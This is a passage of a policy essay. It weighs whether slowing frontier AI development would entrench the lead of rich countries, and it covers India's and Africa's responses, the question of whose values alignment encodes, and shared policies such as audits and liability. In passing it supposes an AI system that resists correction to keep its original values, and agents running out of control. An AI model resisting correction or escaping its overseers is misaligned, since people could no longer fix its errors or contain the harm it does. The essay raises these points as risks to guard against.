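Critics of digital colonialism who accept one of these arguments may still oppose the most obvious response, slowing down frontier AI, because a slowdown could leave the leading countries permanently ahead.

People have long made this complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and forbids all other members from acquiring them. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, compares AI with the 1953 American offer to share peaceful nuclear technology, and asks whether the Global South will own AI or rent it.

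The complaint became pressing on 28 July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing AI research themselves. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

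In September Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that the whole world eventually do the same. But he also wants democracies to stay ahead of China, as Kumari (2026) explains in *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War script". The accusation, according to The Indian Express' *In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*, is that the Americans would widen their lead by restricting China and then negotiate a slowdown for both sides.

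The suspicion has some basis. Daily Maverick reports that some of the companies whose staff signed the July letter had earlier asked the Trump administration for strict export controls on advanced chips, with exceptions only for close American allies. If such controls kept a country from buying the chips, it couldn't catch up no matter how long the leaders waited.

Whether a slowdown freezes the hierarchy depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a Californian laboratory is 30 points ahead of one in Bengaluru on some measure of capability, and gains 10 points a year while the Bengaluru laboratory gains 6. If neither slows down, the gap grows to 50 points in five years. If both stop, it stays at 30. If only the Californian laboratory stops, the other catches up in five years. These numbers are invented, and the last result is too optimistic if the Bengaluru laboratory improves mainly by learning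 from the leader. But the example shows that even a freeze on both can leave the follower closer to the leader than a race would.

*Don't bet on an AI trickle-down*, a commentary in the Indian Express, similarly argues that AI helps its owners build better AI, so a leader's advantage grows and a temporary lag becomes permanent. If that is right, critics who oppose a slowdown to protect latecomers are defending a race that leaves latecomers behind.

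A fair agreement would therefore limit the most capable systems and let everyone else develop up to the same limit. It would be more like a speed limit than the nuclear treaty, though the leaders would keep the chips, money and customers they already had. An associate fellow of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, doubts that any such limit could work, arguing in The Indian Express' *On AI, the US and China have an outdated arms race mindset* that AI models are easy to copy, unlike the material for a bomb. This is true of published models, but training a new frontier model takes a huge data centre, which is much harder to hide.

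### How the South has responded

India's government sees no reason to pause, because India isn't at the frontier. Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, reports that the country's AI programme has chosen to support 20 proposals for home-grown models, 12 of them for large language models. The IT ministry doesn't dismiss the safety concerns, and is tightening the rules on reporting cyber incidents that involve AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) likewise say that getting people to use AI and dealing with the consequences are more immediate concerns for India.

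Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* gives both sides of the argument about hierarchy. Regulation could raise barriers for young companies and force India to rely on foreign platforms, but a pause among the leaders could give India a chance to become an alternative to them. Both predictions may be correct, depending on the rule. OpenAI could easily afford a rule that costs $10 million to follow, but the same rule would put a start-up in Pune out of business. A rule that applies only to the largest models wouldn't affect the start-up.

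By contrast, Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa signed the declaration that Finland and Norway organised in September. The text, published in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". It also calls for every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. India is not among the signatories. The organisers deliberately left out any request for a slowdown, according to the Greek report *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (InfoCom, 2026). That omission probably made it easier for Southern leaders to sign.

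These promises are still weak. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the declaration isn't binding and sets no technical thresholds. But the declaration shows that a government can ask for both human control and a fairer distribution of AI.

### More national programmes, more developers

Safety researchers criticize sovereignty because, if every country that fears dependence builds advanced AI, more developers will be competing and inspectors will have more laboratories to watch.

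The danger from India's programme is small for now. Its language models include two from the company Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ministry says these models serve domestic needs and aren't competing with the most advanced systems. Few countries can go much further. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, though they needn't depend on America or China.

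The complaint would become serious if a national programme succeeded. A government that had spent billions to reach the frontier would be reluctant to stop there, and its rivals would cite its progress as a reason to hurry. Critics of dependence could avoid this by asking for models good enough to run public services rather than a national version of GPT-6. They would then have to accept some dependence for tasks those models can't do.

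The US has made it hard for other countries to accept staying away from the frontier of AI development. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its most capable models, and the company suspended access for everyone until the restrictions were lifted on 1 July. An Indian hospital that relied on those models would have lost access even if it had done nothing wrong. If the leading countries want others to stay away from the frontier, they will have to offer access that a president can't withdraw overnight.

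### Which humans, and whose values?

Almost any government can support human control of AI. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI development remain "always under human control". But China's minister of state security lists threats to the country's political security first among AI's dangers. He may take control to mean that a system never helps a user criticise the Communist Party.

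The conquest of Mexico illustrates why human control of an agent is not enough to protect the people it is sent to conquer. Cortés was out of control, since the governor of Cuba had tried to stop his expedition and later sent soldiers to arrest him. If the governor had succeeded, he would have regained control of his agent, but he would probably have sent someone more obedient to conquer the Aztecs.

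Kumari's article on US-China rivalry reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI fears both that people will lose control of AI and that one person or company will gain too much power from it. Solving the first problem could worsen the second, because AI that never disobeys would also be useful to a dictator.

Alignment could also preserve the values of the people who align a model. Suppose a developer trains a model to treat land without a title deed as unowned, and twenty governments use it to settle land claims. Even if the model followed its instructions perfectly, herders in all twenty countries would lose pastures they have shared for centuries, and a more reliable model would make the same mistake more consistently.

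This is a strong objection to treating human control as enough, but not a good reason to do without it. If the herders win their case, somebody has to be able to change the model. A system that resists correction would keep its first values, whether they came from California, Beijing or an accident of training. The herders need both a model that people can correct and a right to have it corrected, because either alone is of little use to them.

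### Policies that both sides could support

Some policies would help against both foreign domination and loss of control, though each has a gap that supporters would need to fill.

| Policy | Help against foreign domination | Help against loss of control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Companies must answer to people they don't employ | Evaluators may find dangerous behaviour before release | Auditors may all come from rich countries |
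| Shared incident reports | Victims learn which company is responsible | Others can contain a runaway agent sooner | Companies may not notice or admit an incident |
| Liability | Victims can claim compensation | Careless testing becomes expensive | Courts may be far away, and money can't undo a catastrophe |
| Veto over deployment | Countries can refuse systems that don't suit them | Officials can keep agents out of vital services | It doesn't stop an agent that breaks in |

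Audits already have supporters on several sides, including Amodei and the leaders who signed the September declaration. Sandeep Kumar Shukla, who directs a technology institute in Hyderabad, says in Mint's *US-China rivalry threatens global AI safeguards* that the world needs ways to inspect frontier systems. He would regulate military uses of AI rather than stop particular countries from developing it. He expects a global agreement to take decades. If evaluators from Kenya or India joined existing audits, they would do some good much sooner.

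Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch prefers liability. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that we are losing control of the companies, not of a technology, and that prison sentences or billions in fines would soon end their irresponsible behaviour. His diagnosis leaves out that even a law-abiding company afraid of punishment could lose control of its system. But his remedy would make such a loss less likely, particularly if companies had to pay for near misses as well as disasters.

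A veto is easiest to defend for systems that a country would use itself, such as an agent that runs its power grid. A veto over what a company releases elsewhere would go much further, and the September declaration doesn't include a demand for one. If every country had such a veto, a single government could block a medical model that all the others wanted.

People from the two camps seem able to work together. The signatories of a statement published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders, include Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI; Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist critical of how people talk about intelligent machines; and Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy. *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* reports that the Nigerian group Media Rights Agenda backed an appeal that warns of mass unemployment, human rights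 violations and growing difficulty in controlling AI.

Open-weight models are more likely to divide them. The Takshashila fellow wants India to rely on such models because no single government can switch them off. A safety researcher may oppose publishing the most capable ones for the same reason. They could still agree to publish a small model that classifies crop diseases, even if they disagreed about one that can hack into a bank's computers.

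They are also likely to disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. This gives latecomers a cheap way to catch up. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" as part of his argument for keeping authoritarian governments from overtaking America, while denying that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. Copying a model's abilities without its safeguards could be dangerous. But Anthropic is asking for protection that the writers whose work trained its models mostly didn't get, and a critic of digital colonialism will ask why the company's data should be protected when her country's was not.
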